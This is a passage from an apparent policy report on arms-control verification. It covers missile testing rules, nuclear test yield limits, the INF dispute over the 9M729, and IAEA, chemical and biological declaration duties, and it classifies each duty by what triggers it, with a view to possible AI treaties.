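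In the 1980s the Soviet Union used its allowance for one new missile on the SS-24 and presented the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13 from the 1960s. The United States objected that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by far more than the permitted five per cent. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight. The definition was precise enough, but the parties had not agreed on a throw-weight for the older missile.

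Critics of the treaty thought Soviet negotiators had caused such disputes deliberately. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that they had left important terms open to suit weapons the Soviet Union would soon test. That may be true of some clauses, though the Soviet Union also conceded a good deal over Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

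### Encrypted telemetry

Throw-weight can't be photographed, so outsiders work it out largely from telemetry, which records the missile's acceleration and engine behaviour. Counting rules based on tests therefore depended on whether the other side could read the telemetry. Under SALT II (FAS text), the parties could encrypt telemetry except where this impeded verification of the treaty.

Soviet engineers encrypted much of the telemetry from their missile tests. When the United States complained, Soviet officials asked which measurements it needed. American officials would not answer, because a list would have told Moscow what their listening stations could pick up and use. The ban on encryption that impedes verification was almost impossible to enforce, since proving a breach meant disclosing intelligence methods.

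START I, signed in 1991, replaced this with disclosure by default. Article X of the U.S. State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* required each party to broadcast all the telemetry from every flight test of a strategic missile, without encrypting it, jamming it or sealing it in a capsule for later recovery. Afterwards the party had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and data to help interpret them. Each side could exempt up to eleven flight tests a year, with a limit of four for any type tested with a device for dispensing warheads. A test that used both encryption and capsules counted twice.

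The testing party still chose what to measure, so it could leave out a revealing instrument. But its own engineers needed the data too, so doing that would have made the test less useful.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 limited tests to restrain another capability, the power of nuclear warheads. It prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The figure was a political choice. Roland Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that his Soviet delegation put the question off until the two leaders met and expected a number in the low hundreds. Edward Ifft, his American counterpart, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the limit was a real constraint. Between 1972 and 1976, the Soviet Union held at least 24 tests with reported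 yields above the limit, and the United States held at least 13.

A laboratory can plan a test's yield but can't guarantee it. Suppose that actual yields scatter around the planned figure with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. If the laboratory plans for 150 kilotons, the treaty limit, about half of its tests will exceed it. If it plans for 125, the limit is two standard deviations away, and only about one test in forty will exceed it. But by leaving that margin, the laboratory gives up some of the yield the treaty allows. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, a White House memorandum of 1976, Brent Scowcroft wrote that the United States would draw no distinction between "actual" and "design" yield in interpreting the treaty, and would test at design yields up to the full 150 kilotons.

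Some tests would then exceed the limit by accident. The two governments had an understanding, quoted in FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, that one or two "slight, unintended breaches per year" would not be a violation, but would be a cause for concern and, if either side asked, for consultations. Nobody fixed how large a slight breach could be, and Scowcroft instructed the American ambassador in Moscow not to commit his government to any figure. Fred Iklé (1976), director of the US arms control agency, had already called the understanding "too loose" in a memorandum to Scowcroft, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, and asked for tighter criteria. He correctly expected trouble in monitoring compliance.

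The monitoring side had only the shaking of the ground to go by, recorded thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists convert the magnitude *m* of the signal into a yield *Y* with a formula of roughly this form:

*m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The constant *a* depends on the rock around the explosion and along the path to the instruments. Doubling the yield raises the magnitude by only about 0.23, so an error of that size in *a* can make a lawful test of 150 kilotons look like one of 300. American estimates drew on experience in Nevada, where the rock is softer and absorbs more of the blast than the rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The same explosion produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan, so a formula suited to Nevada overstated the yield of Soviet tests.

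Newspapers soon reported charges of Soviet cheating. In 1977 the Carter administration adjusted its method of estimating yields to account for the difference between the test sites, and tests that had seemed to be around 300 kilotons came out below the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* treated the correction as a way of avoiding a confrontation, and added that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit. The timing was convenient, but British seismologists, who allowed more fully for the geology, also arrived at lower yields, and Ifft reports that American experts eventually accepted the British estimates as more accurate. To his knowledge, nobody has established whether the Soviet Union exceeded the limit, and the United States may have exceeded it too.

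Under the treaty, the two sides had agreed to exchange the yields, locations and geology of selected tests to calibrate the formula, but only after ratification. The accusations made ratification harder, so from 1976 both sides observed the limit without the data they needed to check each other's compliance.

They fixed this in 1990 with a new protocol that required advance notice of every test. If the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, the other side could inspect on site, and above 50 it could measure the yield directly. Its technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the explosion and calculated the yield from the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable. Each country had tested its method at the other's site in 1988. The protocol's definition, reproduced by the University of Minnesota, counts explosions within two kilometres and a tenth of a second of one another as a single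 test. This prevented a government from staying under a threshold by dividing one test into several simultaneous ones, the way Russia could later divide its military exercises.

The extra duties depended on planned yield, which the testing country forecast itself. A false forecast carried some risk of exposure, because seismic stations would record the explosion. The system was little used. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before testing stopped in 1992, and the Soviet moratorium of 1991 left the Americans with no tests to monitor.

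FAS says the threshold made it impossible to test weapons beyond the fractional-megaton range. Even perfect enforcement would not have stopped laboratories from building them. In the 1980s the United States fielded the B83 bomb (up to about 1.2 megatons) and the W88 warhead (around 475 kilotons). American designers tested at lower yields and relied on calculation and earlier experience to predict performance at full yield.

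### A cruise missile's range, and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. For types it did not list by name, the treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which it had been tested, and a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel. SALT II had already used the same definition for cruise missiles.

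The rules differed because flight tests are better evidence of a ballistic missile's range than of a cruise missile's. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts, so radar can establish its path quite well, and militaries seldom trust a range they have never tested. A cruise missile flies like a small aircraft. Testers can fly it in circles, land it early or fill the tank halfway, so a short test is little evidence of how far it could go. A rule based on tests would have been easy to cheat. The design rule closed that loophole, but it relied on a quantity that outsiders could not see.

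Russia's RS-26 showed the weakness of the ballistic rule. In 2012 it flew a little more than 5,500 kilometres, perhaps with a light payload. That one flight made it an intercontinental missile and put it outside the INF Treaty, although most of its later flights covered about 2,000 kilometres and it seemed well suited to targets in Europe. This testing was probably lawful, and the United States did not charge a violation. American officials later said that the Oreshnik, which Russia fired at Dnipro in 2024, was based on the RS-26.

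The INF Treaty broke down over a Russian cruise missile. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a forbidden missile, which it identified in 2017 as the 9M729. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account in November 2018. The treaty allowed a party to test missiles intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each series of tests looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile of intermediate range.

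Russia denied this. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign officers near Moscow and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. It described the missile as an upgrade of the 9M728, with a heavier warhead and therefore a slightly shorter range. The United States did not attend, and objected that a stationary display could not show how far a missile flies. Russia had also cited a test of less than 480 kilometres in 2017. Test distance mattered under the rule for ballistic missiles, but a short flight by a cruise missile proved nothing either way, because what mattered was how much fuel the missile could carry.

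NATO endorsed the American finding in December 2018, but the United States did not publish the tracking data behind it, so outsiders have to weigh Coats's detailed account against Russia's denial. Coats's account is more convincing because it explains why Russia would run two separate series of tests, and because allies with access to some of the intelligence accepted it. Inspectors might have settled the matter by examining the fuel tank, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

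### New missiles and prototypes under START I

START I linked its counting rules to a long list of notices. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* specifies the event that triggers each notice. The main notices for new weapons are listed below.

| Event | When notice was due | What it had to contain |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype missile leaves the factory | At least 48 hours before | Dimensions, launch weight, calculated throw-weight |
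| Eighth flight test of a new type of missile | At least 7 days before | Greatest throw-weight shown in the first seven flights |
| Prototype becomes a "new type" | Within 5 days after the twentieth flight test, or at least 30 days before first deployment, if earlier | Technical data, and the date of an exhibition for the other side |
| First heavy bomber of a new type leaves the assembly building | Within 5 days after | Type, category, factory and date |
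| First flight test of a new kind of strategic weapon | Within 30 days after | Description and date |

A developer could also have a prototype classed as a new type earlier by declaring that the missile now counted for warheads and throw-weight. A party also had to give notice of whether a new missile was meant for mobile launchers, which are harder to find than silos. The notice was due within five days after the earliest of three events: the missile's first flight from a mobile launcher, its eighth flight from a fixed launcher, or the departure of the twentieth prototype from the factory. This made the notice difficult to delay, because a party that avoided one event would reach another if it continued the programme.

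All of these are activity triggers. Another clause comes closer to an achievement trigger than anything else in the major arms treaties. If a flight test demonstrated a throw-weight greater than the "accountable" value for that missile type, the party had to report the new value within five days.

With an achievement trigger, silence usually leaves open whether there was no achievement or a hidden one. That problem was much smaller here because the other side had received notice of the launch under the 1988 agreement, had tracked the flight and in most cases held the telemetry. It could calculate the throw-weight itself and compare. The duty to report an achievement worked because there were also duties to announce the test and make its data available.

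START I also counted warheads on new missile types from tests. It used the largest number with which the type had flown, including any rehearsed releases. For most new types it also set a minimum, calculated by dividing 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight (the weight it could lift) by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it. For a missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest tested reentry vehicle of 150 kilograms, this gives 5.3, so the missile counted as carrying at least five warheads even if it had never flown with more than three. The minimum guarded against a party testing with few warheads and adding more later.

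The rules still had gaps. A party did not have to report an improvement in accuracy, and changes too small to create a new type did not trigger the notices for new types. A party could also fly a new kind of weapon for the first time before having to report it. The treaty also had an end date. In 2007 Russia began testing the RS-24 with multiple warheads. Some American critics regarded it as the existing Topol-M with more warheads, though START I counted the Topol-M as carrying only one. Russia called the RS-24 a new type and put it into service only after the treaty expired in December 2009.

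### When a test is good evidence of a capability

A test can stand in for a capability only if the developer needs to run the test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one of that design before, because its physicists were sure it would work. A treaty that defined nuclear capability by a first test would have missed that bomb. Intercontinental missiles are more complicated, and in the 1970s no general would have relied on a model that had not flown many times. Better simulation makes developers less dependent on tests, as American warhead designers found under the 150-kiloton limit.

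The rival must also be able to measure the right quantity, not just detect the event. Seismologists easily detected the large Soviet explosions but argued for years about their yield. The direct measurements of 1990 and the START I tapes both required help from the country doing the testing, which cooperated partly because it received the same help in return.

The test result also has to apply to the items that weren't tested. Missiles of one type are built in the same factory from the same drawings, so a single flight provides evidence about hundreds of them, whereas the developer of an AI model can keep changing it after an evaluation. Treaty rules on new missile types existed to identify when an old test was no longer a reliable guide.

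Finally, a successful test shows the minimum a weapon can do, whereas treaties limit the maximum. Negotiators dealt with this by overcounting, treating silos that held single-warhead missiles as MIRVed and crediting missiles with warheads they had never carried. This disadvantaged the side that owned the weapons, but governments accepted it when the limits were high enough to absorb the overcount and the other side was bound by the same rule.

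## 1991 to 2021: nuclear, chemical and biological declarations after hidden programmes came to light

Militaries need to flight-test a missile before they trust it, and satellites can see those tests, but a country can make bomb material, nerve agent or anthrax indoors without any visible test. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons therefore depend heavily on what each government declares about its own materials, factories and laboratories. Several governments hid large programmes, some by lying and some by leaving out things that no rule required them to declare. When the programmes came to light, other governments mostly responded by asking for wider declarations and for notice of activities at an earlier stage.

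### Nuclear material and plants before 1991

The NPT requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their agreements follow a 1972 model text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A state must first make a status declaration, an initial report on all its nuclear material subject to safeguards, within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. After that, most reports have activity triggers. If the amount of material in an accounting area changes, for example because a reactor has produced plutonium, the state must report the change within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. There is also an incident trigger, which requires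 the state to report without delay if it believes it may have lost more material than an agreed limit.

Exports show how these rules can take account of what material is good for. A state must normally give two weeks' notice before preparing to ship more than one "effective kilogram" abroad. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the unit works like this:

effective kilograms = mass in kilograms × (enrichment)²

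Enrichment is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A shipment of 100 kilograms of reactor fuel at 5 per cent counts as 0.25 effective kilograms and needs no notice, while 100 kilograms at 90 per cent, suitable for bombs, counts as 81. An army can avoid giving notice of a large exercise by splitting it into smaller ones, but a state can't do the same with exports, because shipments to the same country within three months count together.

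A state building a new plant had to supply design information, including the plant's purpose, location and nominal capacity, "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived. More detailed documents called subsidiary arrangements set the deadline at 180 days before that. A large plant takes years to build, so a government could lawfully have one nearly finished before telling anyone.

The system had two other large gaps. Full accounting began only once uranium was pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, and the system did not cover research or manufacturing that used no nuclear material. The IAEA also did not systematically search published sources for signs of secret work. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, this may have been partly because of an unspoken assumption that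 national intelligence services would detect any secret programme and tell the IAEA where it was.

### What Iraq did not have to report

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. They found a large weapons programme aimed at enriching uranium by several methods, mainly with electromagnets and centrifuges. Inspectors had been visiting the Tuwaitha research centre for years to check two reactors and a fuel laboratory, while scientists in other buildings there worked on the secret programme. Foreign intelligence services were intercepting Iraq's purchases of centrifuge equipment in the year before the war, but they did not direct the IAEA to any secret site.

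Iraq broke its safeguards agreement in several ways, such as separating plutonium from uranium it had irradiated without telling the IAEA and running secret plants that contained nuclear material. But *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol* also lists activities that Iraq had no firm duty to declare at the time. Iraq had produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at Al Qaim, but it was not yet pure enough for full accounting. Its plants at Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer were well under construction, but they had received no nuclear material and the 180-day declaration deadline had not arrived. Its engineers had also machined magnet poles and balanced centrifuge rotors without using any uranium. This work was so specialised that it would have revealed the programme if the IAEA had known about it.

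Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this persuaded governments to strengthen the system considerably. They dealt with the gaps one by one, asking for notice of activities that the old rules had missed, rather than trying to write a duty to report progress towards a bomb.

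### Moving the date for new plants

In November 1991 the IAEA's staff proposed that states supply design information as soon as they decided to build a plant. The nuclear-armed states on the IAEA's Board of Governors supported this, except for China, which did not comment. They had little to lose, because the duty would not apply to their own plants. Governments that would have to comply had more doubts. Germany, with support from Canada, Egypt and Cuba, argued that it would be hard to tell which information was relevant so early in a project. India and Zaire objected that the earliest details were too trivial to justify the expense of collecting them. Brazil and Argentina suggested supplying the information in stages.

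The Board adopted a version of that compromise in February 1992. A state would give preliminary information when it decided to build, add more as the design developed, and complete the IAEA's questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began. The earlier rule also used 180 days, but didn't count them from the start of construction. For a plant that takes four years to build, the change makes the full description due about four years earlier.

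The new rule is known as modified Code 3.1, after the clause it replaced in the subsidiary arrangements. Both versions have activity triggers. The modified version gives much more warning, but outsiders find it harder to date a decision than the arrival of uranium, since a decision may be a signature on a document or a conversation between two officials. Each state had to agree to the change individually, because each has its own subsidiary arrangements with the IAEA.

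### When did Iran have to declare Fordow?

Iran accepted the modified code only in February 2003, after an opposition group had revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007, during a dispute with the Security Council over enrichment, Iran informed the IAEA in writing that it would return to the old 180-day rule. The IAEA replied that neither side could change the arrangement alone.

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, which turned out to be inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Inspectors visited in October and found space for about 3,000 centrifuges. Much of the piping was in place, but there were no centrifuges and, according to Iran, no nuclear material. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal", but Acton (2009) disputed this in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*.

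Both men described the same plant and the same letter, but they disagreed about which event had triggered the duty. Most of the dates come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009).

| Rule and account of events | Event that set the deadline | When notice was due |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Arrival of nuclear material, with operation planned for 2011 | About mid-2010 at the earliest |
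| Modified code, on Iran's account | Decision to build, in the second half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 |
| Modified code, if Iran had decided by the time design work allegedly began | Decision to build, by 2006 | 2006 at the latest |

Iran's letter was therefore at least nine months early, about two years late or about three years late, depending on which code applied and when Iran took the decision. If Iran took the decision in 2006, its argument about the 2007 letter would not help it, because it had not yet tried to go back to the old code.

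Iran said it had wanted a reserve site in case Natanz was attacked, and that its atomic energy organisation received the Fordow site only in the second half of 2007. The IAEA had satellite images showing construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work had begun in 2006. The images could not show whether the construction was originally meant for an enrichment plant, because Iran said Fordow was one of several protected sites it had prepared for various organisations, and tunnels built for different purposes look much the same. The IAEA asked to interview the project manager and the plant's designers and to see the original drawings. It also asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared plant, which it would have had no reason to ask under the old rule.

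The law was less clear than either Ahmadinejad or his critics suggested. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), issued six months before Iran declared Fordow, concerned a reactor at Arak and a power plant that Iran had announced for Darkhovin. It found Iran's refusal to supply early design information inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements. But Iran's main safeguards agreement required the information only "as early as possible", and the IAEA had accepted for some 22 years that the 180-day rule met this requirement. The adviser therefore found it difficult to conclude that following the 180-day rule breached the safeguards agreement itself. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) describes a related argument between Acton, who regards subsidiary arrangements as binding contracts, and the lawyer Dan Joyner, who concluded that they may have no legal force.

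The IAEA's view that Iran could not drop the modified code on its own seems more convincing, since a deadline that one side can move at will is of little use to the other. In any case, the Security Council decided in 2010 that Iran must apply the modified code (United Nations, 2011). Iran agreed again to apply it under the 2015 nuclear deal, according to South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*, and stopped again in February 2021.

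The IAEA reported that Iran's late notice also left the agency with less time to plan its inspections and less confidence that Iran had no other plants under construction.

### Declaring research that uses no nuclear material

Earlier design notice still did not cover the work on magnets and rotors. The IAEA needed new legal authority for that, and in May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state may choose to add to its safeguards agreement. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the text to a staff draft of May 1996, which a committee of the Board used as its starting point. Some proposals never reached that draft, including one, strongly supported by the United States, for reports on dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

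Under the protocol, a state must give a general description and the location of research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if the research involves no nuclear material. The fuel cycle is the chain of processes from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide a description, and only if the research concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste. The state must also declare the scale of certain manufacturing, such as making centrifuge rotors, and its approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

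The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect. An update covering the previous calendar year is due by 15 May each year, and if nothing has changed the state must say so. These are status declarations about activities, and they can reveal a programme's direction years before it has any enriched uranium. However, if a laboratory first runs a centrifuge at full speed in June, no special notice is due. Its government may mention the work in the update the following May, but only in a general description.

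The protocol also exempts theoretical and basic scientific research. It does not cover experiments with the explosives that compress a bomb's core unless they involve nuclear material, because these experiments are not part of the fuel cycle. A state could therefore learn something very important about building a bomb without having to add anything to its declaration.

The duty can still reveal an old achievement. South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, in connection with its first declaration, South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich a tiny quantity of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. It should already have reported the experiments under its older agreement, because they used nuclear material. But it disclosed them four years after the success, when it had to compile an account of its research.

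Under the protocol, the IAEA may not verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", but it may visit declared research sites to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally with 24 hours' notice.

### South Africa's six weapons

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, the first around 1979, with uranium it had enriched outside IAEA safeguards. It had not joined the NPT, so it had no duty to tell anyone. Soon after he took office in 1989, President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme, and over the next two years technicians dismantled the weapons and melted down their uranium cores. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and concluded its safeguards agreement that September.

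South Africa's initial report listed its nuclear material but did not mention its former nuclear weapons. The report had to cover the material the country held in 1991, and by then the weapons no longer existed. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, South Africa arguably had no obligation to disclose the weapons programme, as long as it no longer had any weapons or undeclared material.

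The IAEA's member states suspected that there was more to learn, and in September 1991 they asked the agency to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. Inspectors investigated a nuclear test shaft at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, which South Africa had hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. They also examined an abandoned building for chain-reaction experiments, just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site, and discrepancies in the nuclear material accounts. Their questions contributed to the decision to disclose the programme. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the six weapons, and his government invited the IAEA to confirm their destruction. The IAEA had access to any relevant site and to former staff, and found no sign that the inventory of nuclear material was incomplete.

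The public learned of South Africa's first weapon about fourteen years after its completion and nearly two years after the country joined the NPT. A status declaration that covered past weapons as well as present material would have shortened that delay by less than two years. Other governments would have learned of the weapon in 1979 only if South Africa had already joined a treaty with an achievement-triggered duty, and a country secretly building a bomb had strong reason not to join one.

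Inspectors can find evidence that a status declaration is false, as they did in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples from its laboratory pointed to several operations. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste stores, North Korea refused, and the IAEA referred the matter through its Board to the Security Council. Inspectors could test the declaration because it made a specific claim and because plutonium leaves traces that they could analyse years later.

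### Chemical stocks and chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires separate declarations for weapons and industry. A new member has 30 days to declare whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, their location, their quantity and its plan for destroying them. It must also declare any factory that has made chemical weapons since the beginning of 1946, and any laboratory or test site set up mainly to develop them. Because this status declaration covers past production, a state in South Africa's position would have had to declare its former factories.

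Some states answered the question candidly. In a 1992 joint declaration with Pakistan, India promised never to develop, produce or acquire chemical weapons, but when it joined the convention it declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent. Eight states have declared stocks totalling about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in 2023.

The convention treats industry differently because many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into plastics, dyes and medicines. It divides the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A state must declare any factory that handles more than a set quantity of a listed chemical.

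| Chemical | Use | Annual quantity above which a plant is declarable |
|---|---|---|
| BZ (Schedule 2) | Incapacitating weapon, some research | 1 kilogram |
| PFIB (Schedule 2) | Toxic by-product of making fluorinated plastics | 100 kilograms |
| Thiodiglycol (Schedule 2) | Inks and dyes, mustard agent | 1 tonne |
| Phosgene (Schedule 3) | Plastics, poison gas in the First World War | 30 tonnes |

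The rules for Schedule 1, which includes sarin and mustard agent, are much stricter. A member may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It need not declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

Each year a government submits two declarations. One covers the past year's production and is due within 90 days of the year's end. The other covers what its factories expect to do in the coming year, and for Schedules 2 and 3 it is due at least 60 days before that year begins. Both have activity triggers. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the triggers include processing and use as well as production, and a plant remains declarable if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years. A plant that makes 1.2 tonnes of thiodiglycol one year and 0.9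 tonnes the next must therefore still be declared, even though its output has fallen below the one-tonne threshold.

These quantities are a poor measure of skill. A chemist who discovers a more lethal compound in a ten-gram sample triggers no industrial declaration, especially if the compound is unlisted. Soviet scientists had developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks by the 1980s, but the convention's members added such agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after someone used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The convention already banned them as weapons, even unlisted. But the yearly industrial declarations depend on the lists, so a new discovery can remain exempt from declaration for decades.

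Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American military action after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation removed and destroyed them. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, set up a team to examine whether the declaration was complete. Syria then amended it more than a dozen times, adding facilities and activities it had omitted, including a plant for making the poison ricin. About twenty questions were still unresolved in 2021. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible, but the government denied this.

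Wasil and colleagues note that Syria eventually lost certain rights under the convention. The other members suspended those rights in April 2021, more than seven years after Syria's first declaration. That declaration was still useful because it led to the destruction of a large stockpile and because each later discovery could be compared with it. But a status declaration lets a government that wants to keep part of its programme choose which part to leave out.

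### Biological research and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any system of declarations or inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they expanded the forms. The returns are due by 15 April and cover, among other things:

- laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms
- national programmes of research on defence against biological weapons
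- factories that make vaccines
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- offensive and defensive research programmes since 1946

The forms on laboratories, defence research and vaccine plants are repeated status declarations, and the form on past programmes is a status declaration about history. Members are also meant to send a first report promptly after an unusual outbreak, so that part has an incident trigger. None of the forms has an achievement trigger. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus had made it kill mice that normally resist it, as well as many vaccinated mice. This became known through a scientific journal, because governments had no form for declaring that their scientists had made a virus more dangerous.

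These exchanges are a political commitment, and in most years before 2021 fewer than half of members sent in a return. About half did in 2021, roughly 90 of 183. Some returns are open only to other governments. One can infer little from a missing return, because most governments that stay silent probably have no weapons programme and few officials to fill in the forms.

A completed form is not strong evidence of compliance either. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed tainted meat. The Soviet Union took part in the information exchange from the first round in 1987, while the programme continued. Wasil and colleagues attribute the programme's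 exposure to defectors, the first important one being Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who fled to Britain in 1989.

The form on past offensive work dates from 1991, so earlier rounds had no direct question about it. Russia admitted in its 1992 return that there had been an offensive programme, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that it had continued in violation of the treaty. Western governments considered the return incomplete, but without inspections they had no agreed way to find out what it omitted.

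### Possession on joining and a new attainment

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021, requires each new member to declare whether it has ever had nuclear weapons and eliminated its programme, whether it still has any, and whether another country keeps any on its territory. South Africa is a member, so the duty now covers the weapons history it left out of its 1991 safeguards report, which had no direct question about weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

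This status declaration is due only once, soon after the state joins. If a member answers no to all three questions and builds a bomb five years later, the treaty does not require a new declaration. The state has already broken the ban on having a bomb, and a duty to announce it would require the state to confess to a violation.

A state that is about to join is in a much easier position. It can choose the date, and it can dismantle its weapons beforehand, as South Africa did, or declare them for destruction, as India did with its mustard agent. Answering honestly then does it fairly little harm, because it can lawfully get rid of what it declares under the treaty. Every state also has to answer, even if it has nothing to report, so other members can at least see who has failed to reply. If the duty arose only on a new attainment, they could not tell a violator's silence from that of a state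 with nothing to declare. Nuclear-armed states sometimes announce new weapons voluntarily, but this does not solve the problem, since they remain free to say nothing.

One clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to an achievement trigger. Members must name each chemical they hold for riot control, such as tear gas, and update the list within 30 days of any change taking effect. A government must therefore report any new agent its police acquire, whether they bought it abroad or had it made domestically. The convention lets police forces hold such chemicals, so a government loses little by reporting a new one.

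## Why states agreed to declare activities and seldom achievements

The table sorts the agreements described so far by what triggers their duties. The last column shows whether a party had to give prompt notice when it attained a new capability.

| Agreement or law | What a party reports | Trigger | Prompt notice of a new capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1936 | Ships planned, begun and completed | Activity | No |
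| Accident Measures Agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accidents, some missile launches | Incident, activity | No |
| Launch and exercise agreements since 1988 | Missile launches, bomber exercises | Activity | No |
| Vienna Document | Exercises, forces held, new equipment | Activity, status | Demonstration within a year of first deployment |
| Threshold Test Ban protocol, 1990 | Nuclear tests and planned yields | Activity | No |
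| START I, 1991 | Flight tests, prototypes, forces held | Activity, status | Throw-weight only, within 5 days |
| IAEA safeguards | Material, plants, research, losses | Status, activity, incident | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Stocks, factories, riot-control agents | Status, activity | Riot-control agents only, within 30 days |
| Biological information exchange | Laboratories, past programmes, outbreaks | Status, incident | No |
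| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Past and present nuclear weapons | Status | No |
| US law on atomic inventions | Useful inventions and discoveries | Achievement | Within 180 days, to the inventor's own government |

No international agreement in the table requires a state to promptly report every new capability it attains. The narrow clauses in START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention come closest. A wider search might find a few more such clauses, but the major treaties all follow the same pattern. Status declarations are common, which shows that states were willing to declare what they already had, but they avoided a continuing duty to report each new capability.

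### What the negotiators compared

Governments have explicitly debated what should trigger a declaration. In the 1990s, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory. Pearson (1997), in *Discriminating Triggers for Mandatory Declarations*, recalls that a group of government experts had already identified declarations as one of the principal measures. A list of working papers from the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which held the talks, includes a discussion paper on triggers submitted by the European Union.

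The negotiators in the BWC Ad Hoc Group were choosing among activities to declare. The group's mandate, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), called for measures covering "all relevant facilities and activities". One of its drafts proposed an initial declaration within 60 days of the protocol taking effect, followed by annual declarations about each year's activities. Another draft would have required a state to declare information it learned later if that information would have belonged in the initial declaration. This duty depended on learning something new, but its purpose was to correct an incomplete first declaration. The talks failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the protocol.

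The IAEA's debate in 1991 and 1992 was also about which activity should trigger the declaration of a new plant, the decision to build it or a later stage of the project.

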